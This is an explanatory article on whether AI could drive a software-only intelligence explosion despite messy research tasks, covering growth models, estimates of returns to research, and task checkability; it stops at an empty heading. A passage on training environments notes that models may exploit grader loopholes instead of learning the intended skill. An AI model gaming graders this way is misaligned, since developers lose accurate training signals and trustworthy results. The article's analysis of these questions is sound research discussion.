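# Could an intelligence explosion run on software alone? The objection from messy tasks

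## What a software-only intelligence explosion is, and why messy tasks might prevent it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence improves faster and faster because AI systems do the work of improving it. The computer scientist I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that machine intelligence would soon far exceed human intelligence. In a software-only intelligence explosion, the stock of computer chips stays fixed and all of the acceleration comes from better programs, training methods and data.

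Researchers disagree about whether a software-only intelligence explosion could happen. One objection is that AI research includes both well-defined and messy tasks. AI systems do best on tasks with a clear goal and a quick, reliable test of success. They do worse on messy tasks, where the goal is vague, background information is missing, the surroundings keep changing or nobody can readily score the result. If messy tasks make up enough of the research and AI stays poor at them, the explosion might never begin.

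### Software, chips and the wider economy

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses "software" to mean almost everything about an AI system apart from the hardware: the structure of the neural network, the algorithm that trains it, the methods for finding good training data, and the "scaffolding", or surrounding programs that, for example, let a model browse the web or chain several models into an agent.

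Better software lets a company do more with the chips it has. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures part of this gain, rises as a model needs less training compute (computing power) to reach a given ability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700. A company can use such a saving to train an equally capable model for less money, or to train a more capable one on the same chips.

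AI systems that do software research create a feedback loop. Their findings make the next systems more capable or let more copies run at once on the same chips, and those systems then do more and better research. But new improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger. Economists express this balance through the return to software research.

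Writers set different thresholds for an explosion. Greenblatt and Mallen speak of a "software-only singularity" when growth has increasing returns solely because AIs add labour to software research. Cunningham and colleagues prefer "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems alone can speed up AI progress, without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. The argument over messy tasks concerns the weaker condition, progress that keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even this does not follow from Good's premise alone, because machines that design better machines could still run into diminishing returns or a shortage of something AI cannot supply.

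Other kinds of intelligence explosion involve the physical world. AI could help design chips and build the factories that make them, so that computing power grows along with the software. It could also raise a company's revenue, or the output of a whole economy, and the money could buy more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues think individual AI firms already benefit from this financial loop.

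The difference affects how much warning everyone else would get. Greenblatt and Mallen argue that greatly expanding chip production would require new factories, which take a long time to build, and would make the AI developer dependent on outsiders such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. Those outsiders would see how powerful AI had become and could bargain over its use. A software-only explosion could happen inside one company's data centres, perhaps within months. In practice the supply of chips would probably keep growing, but Forethought holds it constant to ask whether software alone would be enough.

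### What AI research consists of

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government and academia to discuss the automation of AI research. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), divides AI research work roughly by job title. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and collect or generate data.

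Suppose a team suspects that a model would reason better if its training data included more worked solutions. Somebody has to come up with that idea and judge it worth testing. Engineers then gather or generate the solutions, filter out the bad ones and change the training code. The team trains a few small models with the new data and a few without, and compares them. The new data may make the models better at algebra but slightly worse at conversation. Results from small models also don't always hold for large ones, so somebody must decide whether a bigger test is worth running. If the team keeps the change, it goes with many others into a large training run, which can occupy a company's chips for months and is too expensive to repeat often.

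Companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A task is checkable if the grader can be a reliable program that takes little compute, such as a set of software tests. The company can then repeat this process over a huge number of attempts without human supervision.

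Some AI research is like this. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave examples in *Ryan Greenblatt*, a Dwarkesh Podcast debate with the host, Dwarkesh Patel. Trainers might give a model eight processors and score it on how fast it trains a small language model to a set level of accuracy. Or they might plant a subtle bug in a training recipe for the model to find.

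Checkability also helps while the model is working. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering), Greenblatt describes how an AI can write its own tests, see what fails and try again, so one bad decision rarely ruins the job. There are other tasks that trainers can score but the AI cannot easily check while it works. Greenblatt's impression is that performance drops most between tasks the AI can easily check and these tasks, and drops much less between these and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

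### Messy, hard to check, out of distribution

Toner and colleagues call a task messy if its specification is imprecise, it depends on a lot of context, it involves people or other changing systems, or its success is hard to measure. The list also includes tasks that use scarce resources, since a mistake does more harm when it uses up something the worker cannot replace. This definition is useful, but it makes difficulty of checking a part of messiness. The debate also covers tasks that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples and environments on which developers trained the model. A task can have some of these properties without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

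Fixing a crash in a large, badly documented program is messy because the engineer has to reconstruct missing context while colleagues keep changing the code. Even so, a test can show whether the crash is fixed. Writing an essay on a set topic is less messy, since the instructions are complete and models have trained on many essays, but no program can reliably tell an excellent essay from a mediocre one.

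The board game Dominion is an example of a task that is only out of distribution. It has fixed rules and a definite winner, but Anthropic's model Claude does not play it especially well, according to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026). The internet has plenty of strategy advice for the game, but Reed's explanation is that a model learning from this advice gets practice at writing about Dominion and very little at winning it.

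Independently of these distinctions, tasks also differ in how much they need new ideas and in how much it costs to measure success. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research treats the need for new ideas as a separate dimension, because a task that depends on a clever idea leaves less room for small, corrected steps. As for cost, anyone can measure whether a new network design beats the old one at full size, but only by paying for a large training run.

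The distinctions matter because the problems need different fixes. Better automatic graders would help with the essay, and practice games would help with Dominion, but neither would supply the context missing from the badly documented program. So a finding that AI does poorly on "messy" tasks doesn't establish why, or how easily more training could fix the problem.

### The objection and its two versions

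Nathan Lambert stated the objection early and clearly in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 response to *AI 2027*. In that scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, coding agents develop into research agents and speed up AI research, eventually a hundredfold. Lambert replied that research could speed up this much only if it were limited entirely by computing efficiency and the difficulty of implementation. He argued that machine learning research is "far messier" and depends on exploring data, building intuitions and launching large training runs on a hunch.

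Lambert's example comes from work on Tülu 3, a project to refine language models. A small set of artificial instruction-following data also improved mathematics and reasoning, which Lambert calls a lucky find rather than something anyone could have reached through step-by-step improvement. Lambert also doubted that reinforcement learning would teach models entirely new kinds of problem, because there was no evidence that it could. The article quotes an older, related argument, the "complexity brake" of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, but Allen argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, which would hold even if every research task were clean.

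The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe took up the same worry a little later: AI might keep improving at tasks that people can specify and evaluate cleanly while research as a whole moved only as fast as humans could do the rest. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. To keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, AI must do every part of AI research that limits progress.
2. Some of those parts are messy and out of distribution.
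3. Gains on clean, checkable tasks do not carry over to those parts fast enough.
4. Therefore the loop never starts, or it starts and then stalls.

AI would not have to do every task for an intelligence explosion to happen, since people could go on negotiating office leases without slowing progress. But what limits progress can change. Once writing code takes almost no effort, choosing experiments may become the slow step, and a feedback loop that began well would stall there. Even if messy tasks prevent an intelligence explosion, AI research might still become several times faster and then stay at that speed.

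How fast AI improves at messy work matters just as much, because the objection can still hold if improvement is steady but slow. In a comment on the Interconnects article, a reader who thinks an explosion is likely replied that *AI 2027* already allows for this. In that forecast, AI that fully automates research engineering speeds up research about fivefold. The 25-fold speed-up comes only with AI that matches the best human researchers, including at messy data work. *AI 2027* estimates that getting from the first milestone to the second would take about five years of human research without AI help. On this reading, the two sides disagree mainly about how much fast coding helps and how long it would take to get from there to matching the best researchers.

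The objection so far is that the loop needs skill at messy work in order to run. A different version accepts that the loop may run but doubts that it would produce superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than humans in every domain. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked whether an AI built by an automated laboratory could outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson in 1940s Texas politics, or learn to do better process engineering at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Toner and colleagues discuss this possibility as a problem of "last-mile" data. In their account, AI companies have rich records of AI research but much thinner ones of other industries, so they might automate their own work completely and still struggle elsewhere. Reed, who credits earlier versions of the view to Herbie Bradley and Patel, holds that only deployment in the real economy can supply the missing practice.

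Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so research could accelerate without a matching acceleration in broad capabilities. Whether that counts as an intelligence explosion depends partly on the definition. Forethought uses the term for a process that ends in significantly superhuman AI, which a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency need not produce. Forethought's later article, *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, describes how narrow capabilities could lead to broad ones. The feedback loop would first produce a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and that algorithm could then learn other jobs from messy data collected over a few months.

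### Three replies

There are three main replies to the claim that messy work would keep the loop from running, and Greenblatt has argued for some form of each.

- AI research is clean enough, because so many of its results come out as numbers and a researcher can see partial progress towards them, which is often impossible in mathematics.
- Skill transfers, so that AI trained on a wide range of checkable research tasks also gets better at the judgement calls nobody can score; on the Dwarkesh Podcast Greenblatt expected this transfer to be "pretty good, but not amazing".
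- Abundant clean work makes up for weak research taste, meaning judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, since very fast engineers with unremarkable taste would already speed research up a great deal, although the Redwood Research post concedes that people would still have to provide ideas and some of the taste.

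## The feedback loop and the condition for it to accelerate

Even AI that could do every task in AI research, including the messy ones, might not set off an intelligence explosion, because the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the AI workforce. Most forecasts of a software-only explosion weigh these two effects using a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The model can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

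### Building the model

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and R for research effort, such as the number of researchers at work. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, the model is:

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A larger β means that each improvement slows the next one more.

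While people do the research, R depends on hiring, and companies have to keep adding researchers just to hold the growth rate steady. If AI does all the research, R depends on A. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, every improvement lowers it and progress fizzles out.

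Researchers usually express the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is the return to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is above 1, doubling cumulative effort more than doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling of effort takes less time. If r is below 1, the workforce less than doubles and the next doubling takes longer.

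Forethought's March 2025 article, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time.

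### A worked example

This example assumes that λ = 1, so β = 1/r, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table gives the length of each doubling in months.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
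| 0.8 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | no finite total |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | no finite total |
| 1.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | about 55 |
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | about 20 |

If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last. If r is 1.2, each takes about 11% less time than the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 55 months in total. If r is 2, the total is about 20 months.

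Software progress can still be fast even if it fizzles. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this to the recent yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined, but here the gain would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

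### Why the curve runs to infinity, and what would stop it

Taken literally, the last two rows of the table mean that efficiency becomes infinite after 55 or 20 months. This is an artefact of the equation, which lets doublings get shorter without limit. With r at 2, the first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take just under 20 months. The infinitely many remaining doublings would all happen in the next three weeks. The twenty-first doubling would take about four hours, which is hardly enough time to train and test a new system.

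In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real infinity. Exponential growth describes many processes well in their early stages, before a limit bends the curve into an S shape. A curve that heads for infinity can likewise fit for a while, and if the limit is far away, it may fit over a huge range of improvement.

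One limit on software progress is how much a fixed stock of chips could ever do. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate the distance to this limit in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes about 10^28 arithmetic operations, compared with about 10^24 for everything a human brain learns in a lifetime. Matching the brain's efficiency would then be a 10,000-fold improvement, though they allow for anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold. They add another four to ten factors of ten for learning better than a brain does, since people see little data, spend much of their time on irrelevant material and have brains built under biological constraints. The total is six to 16 factors of ten, which they say involves a fair amount of guesswork.

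As software approaches the ceiling, r has to fall, reaching zero at the ceiling, where more research no longer helps. Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount with every doubling, so an r that starts at 1.2 drops to 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. Progress slows from then on, with most of the possible improvement still to come.

### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r from human research, before AI automates it. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's crudest estimate uses a broad survey of computer science, in which the median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the American programming workforce and the number of computer science graduates grew by roughly 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4, though Forethought urges particular caution about this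 estimate.

The research organisation Epoch AI has made more careful estimates for particular fields, measuring effort by the number of researchers. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists some of these beside later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The table includes two fields outside machine learning: SAT solvers, which determine whether a logical formula can be made true, and linear programming, which finds the best solution under a set of linear constraints.

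| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Image recognition, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Tadepalli |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | – | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Forethought |
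| SAT solvers | 3.5 | – | Forethought |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, and so is the whole range for language models, the field that matters most here. The ranges for image recognition and chess extend from below 1 to above it, so they are consistent with either an explosion or a fizzle.

The figures also measure something slightly different from what matters for the loop. The estimates for image recognition, for instance, track the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers that can run on the available chips depends on the computing power needed to run each one. Tadepalli's own estimate, based mainly on the falling cost of running models, is only 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

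A more serious weakness is that researchers became more numerous over the years these studies cover and also got far more chips for their experiments. If the extra chips produced some of the progress, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. Forethought adds that each new scale of hardware may have made new easy discoveries possible, namely algorithms that only work at that scale. With a fixed number of chips, those discoveries would run out.

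However, more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on a fixed stock of chips. They can also learn a good deal about large models from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Forethought's best guess for r is between 1 and 4 before allowing for fixed hardware, and between about 0.5 and 2 afterward. The second range extends well above and below 1, so the historical record leaves open whether the loop would accelerate even with perfect AI researchers.

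### How much progress in how little time

In an August 2025 article for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden turn these uncertainties into a forecast by simulating what happens after AI fully automates AI research, with the quantity of chips fixed. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, from chips and software combined. Three such years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated that from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

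Their median for r is 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They start from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it in five steps:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and these are worth more than extra copies of the old ones.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding.
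- They lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments no longer grows.
- They lower it to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware.
- They lower it to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI automates research.

Several of these steps are informed guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. Without the first adjustment, the median would be 0.6, which means the feedback loop would fizzle out. Without the fourth, it would be about 2.1. The authors call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

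Progress also accelerates less in the median case than in the worked example, where λ was 1 and an r of 1.2 meant that each doubling took 11% less time than the last. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra labour helps much less than it did there, because researchers get in each other's way and experiments need chips as well as people. In their median case, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 23%, so each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

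Most of the speed comes from the jump at the moment of automation. The simulation replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. Based on surveys of researchers and some simple modelling, Davidson and Houlden guess that this would make software progress between two and 32 times faster, with a median of eight. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software. An eightfold speed-up that lasted a year would therefore produce four years' worth of overall progress, even if nothing accelerated afterwards, so the 60% forecast is mainly about this jump. Acceleration matters more for the 20% forecast of ten years of progress in one, which Davidson and Houlden say requires a distant ceiling and an r that stays high for a long time.

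They also simulate a gradual build-up to full automation. This hardly changes the chance of three years of progress in one year, but it raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to about 32%. They attribute the increase to the higher r and greater distance to the ceiling in this version, which starts earlier, when more of the easy discoveries remain.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both conditions in the calculation are hard to meet. Davidson and Houlden expect r to fall as software improves, and two papers from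 2026 describe bottlenecks that an estimate of r cannot capture.

### The time each generation takes

In the equation, an improvement feeds back into research immediately, but in practice someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more. Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the loop the generation time, and works out what happens when the mathematical model includes it.

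If every generation of AI takes at least three months, there can be at most four generations in a year. Each improves AI by a finite amount, however large, so AI cannot become infinitely capable by any particular date. Growth can still be faster than exponential, for example if each generation brings a larger percentage improvement than the one before.

The curve can become vertical only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Generations lasting one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on would take two years in total, but the total for generations lasting one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on would grow without limit. If the times do shrink fast enough, even adding the same amount of ability each generation would make the curve vertical.

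Infinite progress was never realistic, but the result also affects the weaker claim that progress keeps accelerating. Ord thinks it plausible that generation times will reach a minimum while each generation keeps improving AI by a similar percentage. Growth would then speed up as machines took over from people, settle at a fast but constant exponential rate, and finally level off near some ceiling. The acceleration would be temporary unless each generation brought a bigger percentage improvement than the one before. Ord stresses that this wouldn't make progress safe, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of advances into each year.

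Forethought is more optimistic about shortening the generations. If researchers make training 30 times more efficient, they can make the next run three times shorter and still use ten times as much effective computing power. When Davidson and Houlden add this trade-off to their simulation, the forecast hardly changes. But they assume that training can keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates, which Ord doubts. Some loops are already very short, such as an AI rewriting its own scaffolding in seconds. Ord expects the gains from such loops to run out soon unless the underlying model improves as well.

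### How many researchers can work at once

The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at the same time, so it implies that a company with enough researchers could do a decade's work in an afternoon. If λ is 0.5, meaning that researchers duplicate a lot of each other's work, a hundred times as many researchers still make progress ten times as fast, and ten thousand times as many make progress a hundred times as fast.

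The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't remove the waiting within each run. A million AI researchers would also have to divide the work without duplicating it, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

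Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, "parallelization technology", which covers all the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example. The amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them together. This gives three cases:

- If the means of working in parallel improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual condition on r still decides the outcome.
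- If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In this version of the model, an r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. Past estimates of r are weak evidence about which case applies, since Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit.

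AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start out with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when machines take over the research. But copies of one model tend to share the same biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Hardly anyone has studied when adding more agents stops helping. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed amount of time to work on the same problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient.

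### Where messy tasks enter

Every forecast above that uses r assumes that research effort doubles when efficiency doubles. This is only true if AI labour can replace all research labour, including the messy parts. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of an AI, but more copies won't help if none of them can tell which experiment is worth running. Tadepalli illustrates this with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

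Suppose a typical project takes 100 hours of work, of which AI can do 90 and only people can do the other ten. Even if AI does its share instantly, the project still takes people ten hours, so the same staff can finish at most ten times as many projects. Once research effort has risen tenfold, it stops rising. R in the equation is then fixed while A keeps growing, so the growth rate falls with every improvement, however high r is.

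But the ten hours might not stay at ten. Tadepalli models AI that gradually learns to do more of the tasks, and shows that an explosion doesn't require it to learn them all. The share of work that only people can do has to shrink fast enough, and the AI's efficiency at the rest has to rise fast enough. Neither can make up for the other. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion about a wider loop that includes other fields of research and the money that growth brings in. In their model, bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. Chan and colleagues accept that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, but point out that there is no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

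The historical estimates of r apply to AI labour only if AI can do the same mix of work as the human researchers they are based on. Those researchers wrote the code, but they also chose the experiments, interpreted the odd results and decided what to try next. An r of 1.2 or 1.9 describes what happens when all of that work grows together.

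## Which parts of AI research are messy

An AI company has many jobs besides choosing experiments and writing code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a classification by Epoch AI with six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) lists less visible work, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and informally trying out a model to see how it behaves. Newman expects the list to grow as models take on new uses.

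How well a task suits AI depends largely on how easily someone can check the result, how many tries the budget allows, how much new thinking the task needs and how closely it resembles the tasks models train on. The table rates nine kinds of work on these four criteria. The entries are rough judgements based on the evidence below. The last column is the least certain, because AI companies rarely publish their training tasks.

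| Task | Cost of checking a result | Number of tries | New thinking needed | Distance from training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing faster low-level code | Very low | Almost unlimited | Little | Small |
| Implementing a specified experiment | Low | Many | Little | Small |
| Running small training experiments | Hours on one or a few chips | Dozens | Some | Small |
| Finding bugs in a training run | Low for crashes, high for faults that appear only at full scale | Many at small scale, few at full scale | Some | Small to moderate |
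| Building training environments | Moderate | Many | Some | Moderate |
| Curating data | Low at small scale, high at full scale | Many at small scale, few at full scale | Some | Moderate |
| Proposing new methods | From hours on one chip to a full training run | Many at small scale, few at full scale | A lot | Large |
| Interpreting ambiguous results | The price of more experiments | As many as the computing budget allows | Some to a lot | Moderate to large |
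| Deciding what goes into a very large run | The price of the run | One or a few | Some, plus a lot of judgement | Large |

### Work with a quick and reliable test

Low-level code controls how a chip carries out the arithmetic of training. An engineer who rewrites it can run the old and new versions on the same input, confirm that the results match and time both. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this kind that the company gives each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

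Implementing an experiment that someone else has specified is similar, because a programmer can check a fast new version against a slow one known to be correct. Anthropic reports that Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments.

Small training experiments take longer to check but still produce a clear score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built eight such tasks to test research taste. They keep the real tasks secret, but in their published example the researcher chooses 500 million tokens (fragments of words) from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a very small language model on the selection, and the score measures how well that model predicts new text in each language. The researcher can use one high-end Nvidia chip for 40 hours and sees a score after each attempt.

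Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick, reliable scores, and they concede that real AI research rarely has them. Researchers usually have to build their own measure of progress, which is often flawed. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. The two Claude models they tried did worse without it, and both built their own test sets. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly took its test sets from its own training data, and these often predicted the real score poorly.

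### Work that gets harder to check at full scale

The nine-language example is also a data curation task. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt attributed most of the improvement in pretraining data since 2019 to a better understanding of which data works and how to filter it, which researchers can study without many human experts. But a company chooses data for a far larger model with many uses, some of which have no good score. Newman doubts that any research organisation, automated or not, could quickly improve a model at subjective tasks if it cannot easily evaluate the model's output. Fields such as law and business planning may each need their own ways of generating data and judging results, probably with help from experts.

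Training environments are practice tasks for reinforcement learning, each with a setting to work in and a grader. If the grader has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of learning the intended skill. Finding such loopholes takes work. Jaffe and Sherburn made tasks for testing models, which can have similar loopholes. They spent an average of about 30 hours designing and building each task, and before approving it, they had a person try to cheat on it and then solve it properly.

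In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt was unsure how to classify the task of building environments, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is reasonable and unclear how much harm it does if many are quite flawed. If the harm is small, AI could produce environments in bulk with little checking. By August, Greenblatt thought AI was already fairly good at building them when given some idea of what they should contain.

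Bugs range from obvious to almost invisible. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

A bug that only makes the finished model slightly worse is much harder to find than one that crashes the run. On the podcast, Patel cited rumours that subtle bugs had spoiled several companies' large training runs. Greenblatt expects bug-finding to be one of the easier skills to train, because small experiments can reproduce most bugs, though some appear only when the whole system is running across many machines. Patel also asked whether AI could work out which experiment would reveal the cause of a problem, a skill that very few people seem to have.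 *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that people who monitor large runs rely on rules of thumb and intervene as problems arise, and that there is little data on how much AI can help them.

Even speeding up code becomes messier at full scale. Greenblatt notes in the Redwood Research post that only expensive experiments can show whether many optimisations in a large training run are correct and efficient. Some optimisations also change what the model learns. For example, letting parts of the system run without waiting for each other saves time but may produce a worse model.

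### New methods, unclear results and very large runs

Proposing a method takes almost no time or compute, but testing it can take anything from a few hours on one chip to a full training run. The Jaffe and Sherburn experiments also give some evidence on how inventive AI is. They used an AI model with web access to sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four groups: known recipes with adjusted settings, new combinations of published techniques, published techniques with a structural change, and inventions. There were no inventions among these submissions or among about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

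However, the human experts in the study did not invent any new methods either. They had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, yet 20% of their submissions adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined published techniques and 8% modified a published technique. The result therefore doesn't show that people are better at inventing methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for inventing one to be worthwhile.

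The same study found a clearer human advantage in interpreting results. Two training runs with identical settings can give slightly different scores because they start from different random numbers, so a small improvement may be luck. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later disregarded any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the newest models in the test, rarely repeated an experiment with different random numbers.

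Part of this weakness may be a habit that developers can change. When Jaffe and Sherburn made another model, Claude Opus 5.0, reason more between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. Interpreting an unexpected result is harder to turn into a routine, because the only way to check the interpretation is to run another experiment, and someone has to choose the right one.

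The designers of a very large training run must choose which changes to include without first testing them all together at full scale. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. Its researchers use coding agents heavily, but high-level planning makes up only a tiny share of what the agents write. This could reflect the company's wish to keep people in charge as well as the limits of the agents.

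### How much research is easy to check

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research classifies tasks by who can easily check them (the AI itself, only its developers, or nobody) and by how much they need new ideas. Greenblatt counts an idea as new if it isn't already on the internet. A task is also quite a bit harder for a model if it depends on something that people know but haven't published. AI does best on tasks that need no new ideas and that it can easily check on its own.

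Greenblatt thinks little of today's AI research falls wholly into this easiest category. The clearest examples are implementing an experiment or network design from a precise specification, building well-defined internal tools, and testing prompts or scaffolding against a good, cheap benchmark. Other infrastructure and efficiency work comes close. Most machine learning research at AI companies doesn't, because it either needs expensive experiments to check or takes a fair amount of taste to come up with the idea, set up the experiment or interpret the result.

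If that is right, even superb performance on the easiest tasks would speed research up only moderately before something else became the limit. But Greenblatt is not very confident about how much research falls in the easiest category, and companies might find ways to move more of it there. As an extreme case, he imagines AI that could do all easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but was no better than today's models at anything else. He thinks research would still speed up enormously, probably by a very different route, such as making huge improvements through small experiments alone.

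### The dispute between Greenblatt and Patel

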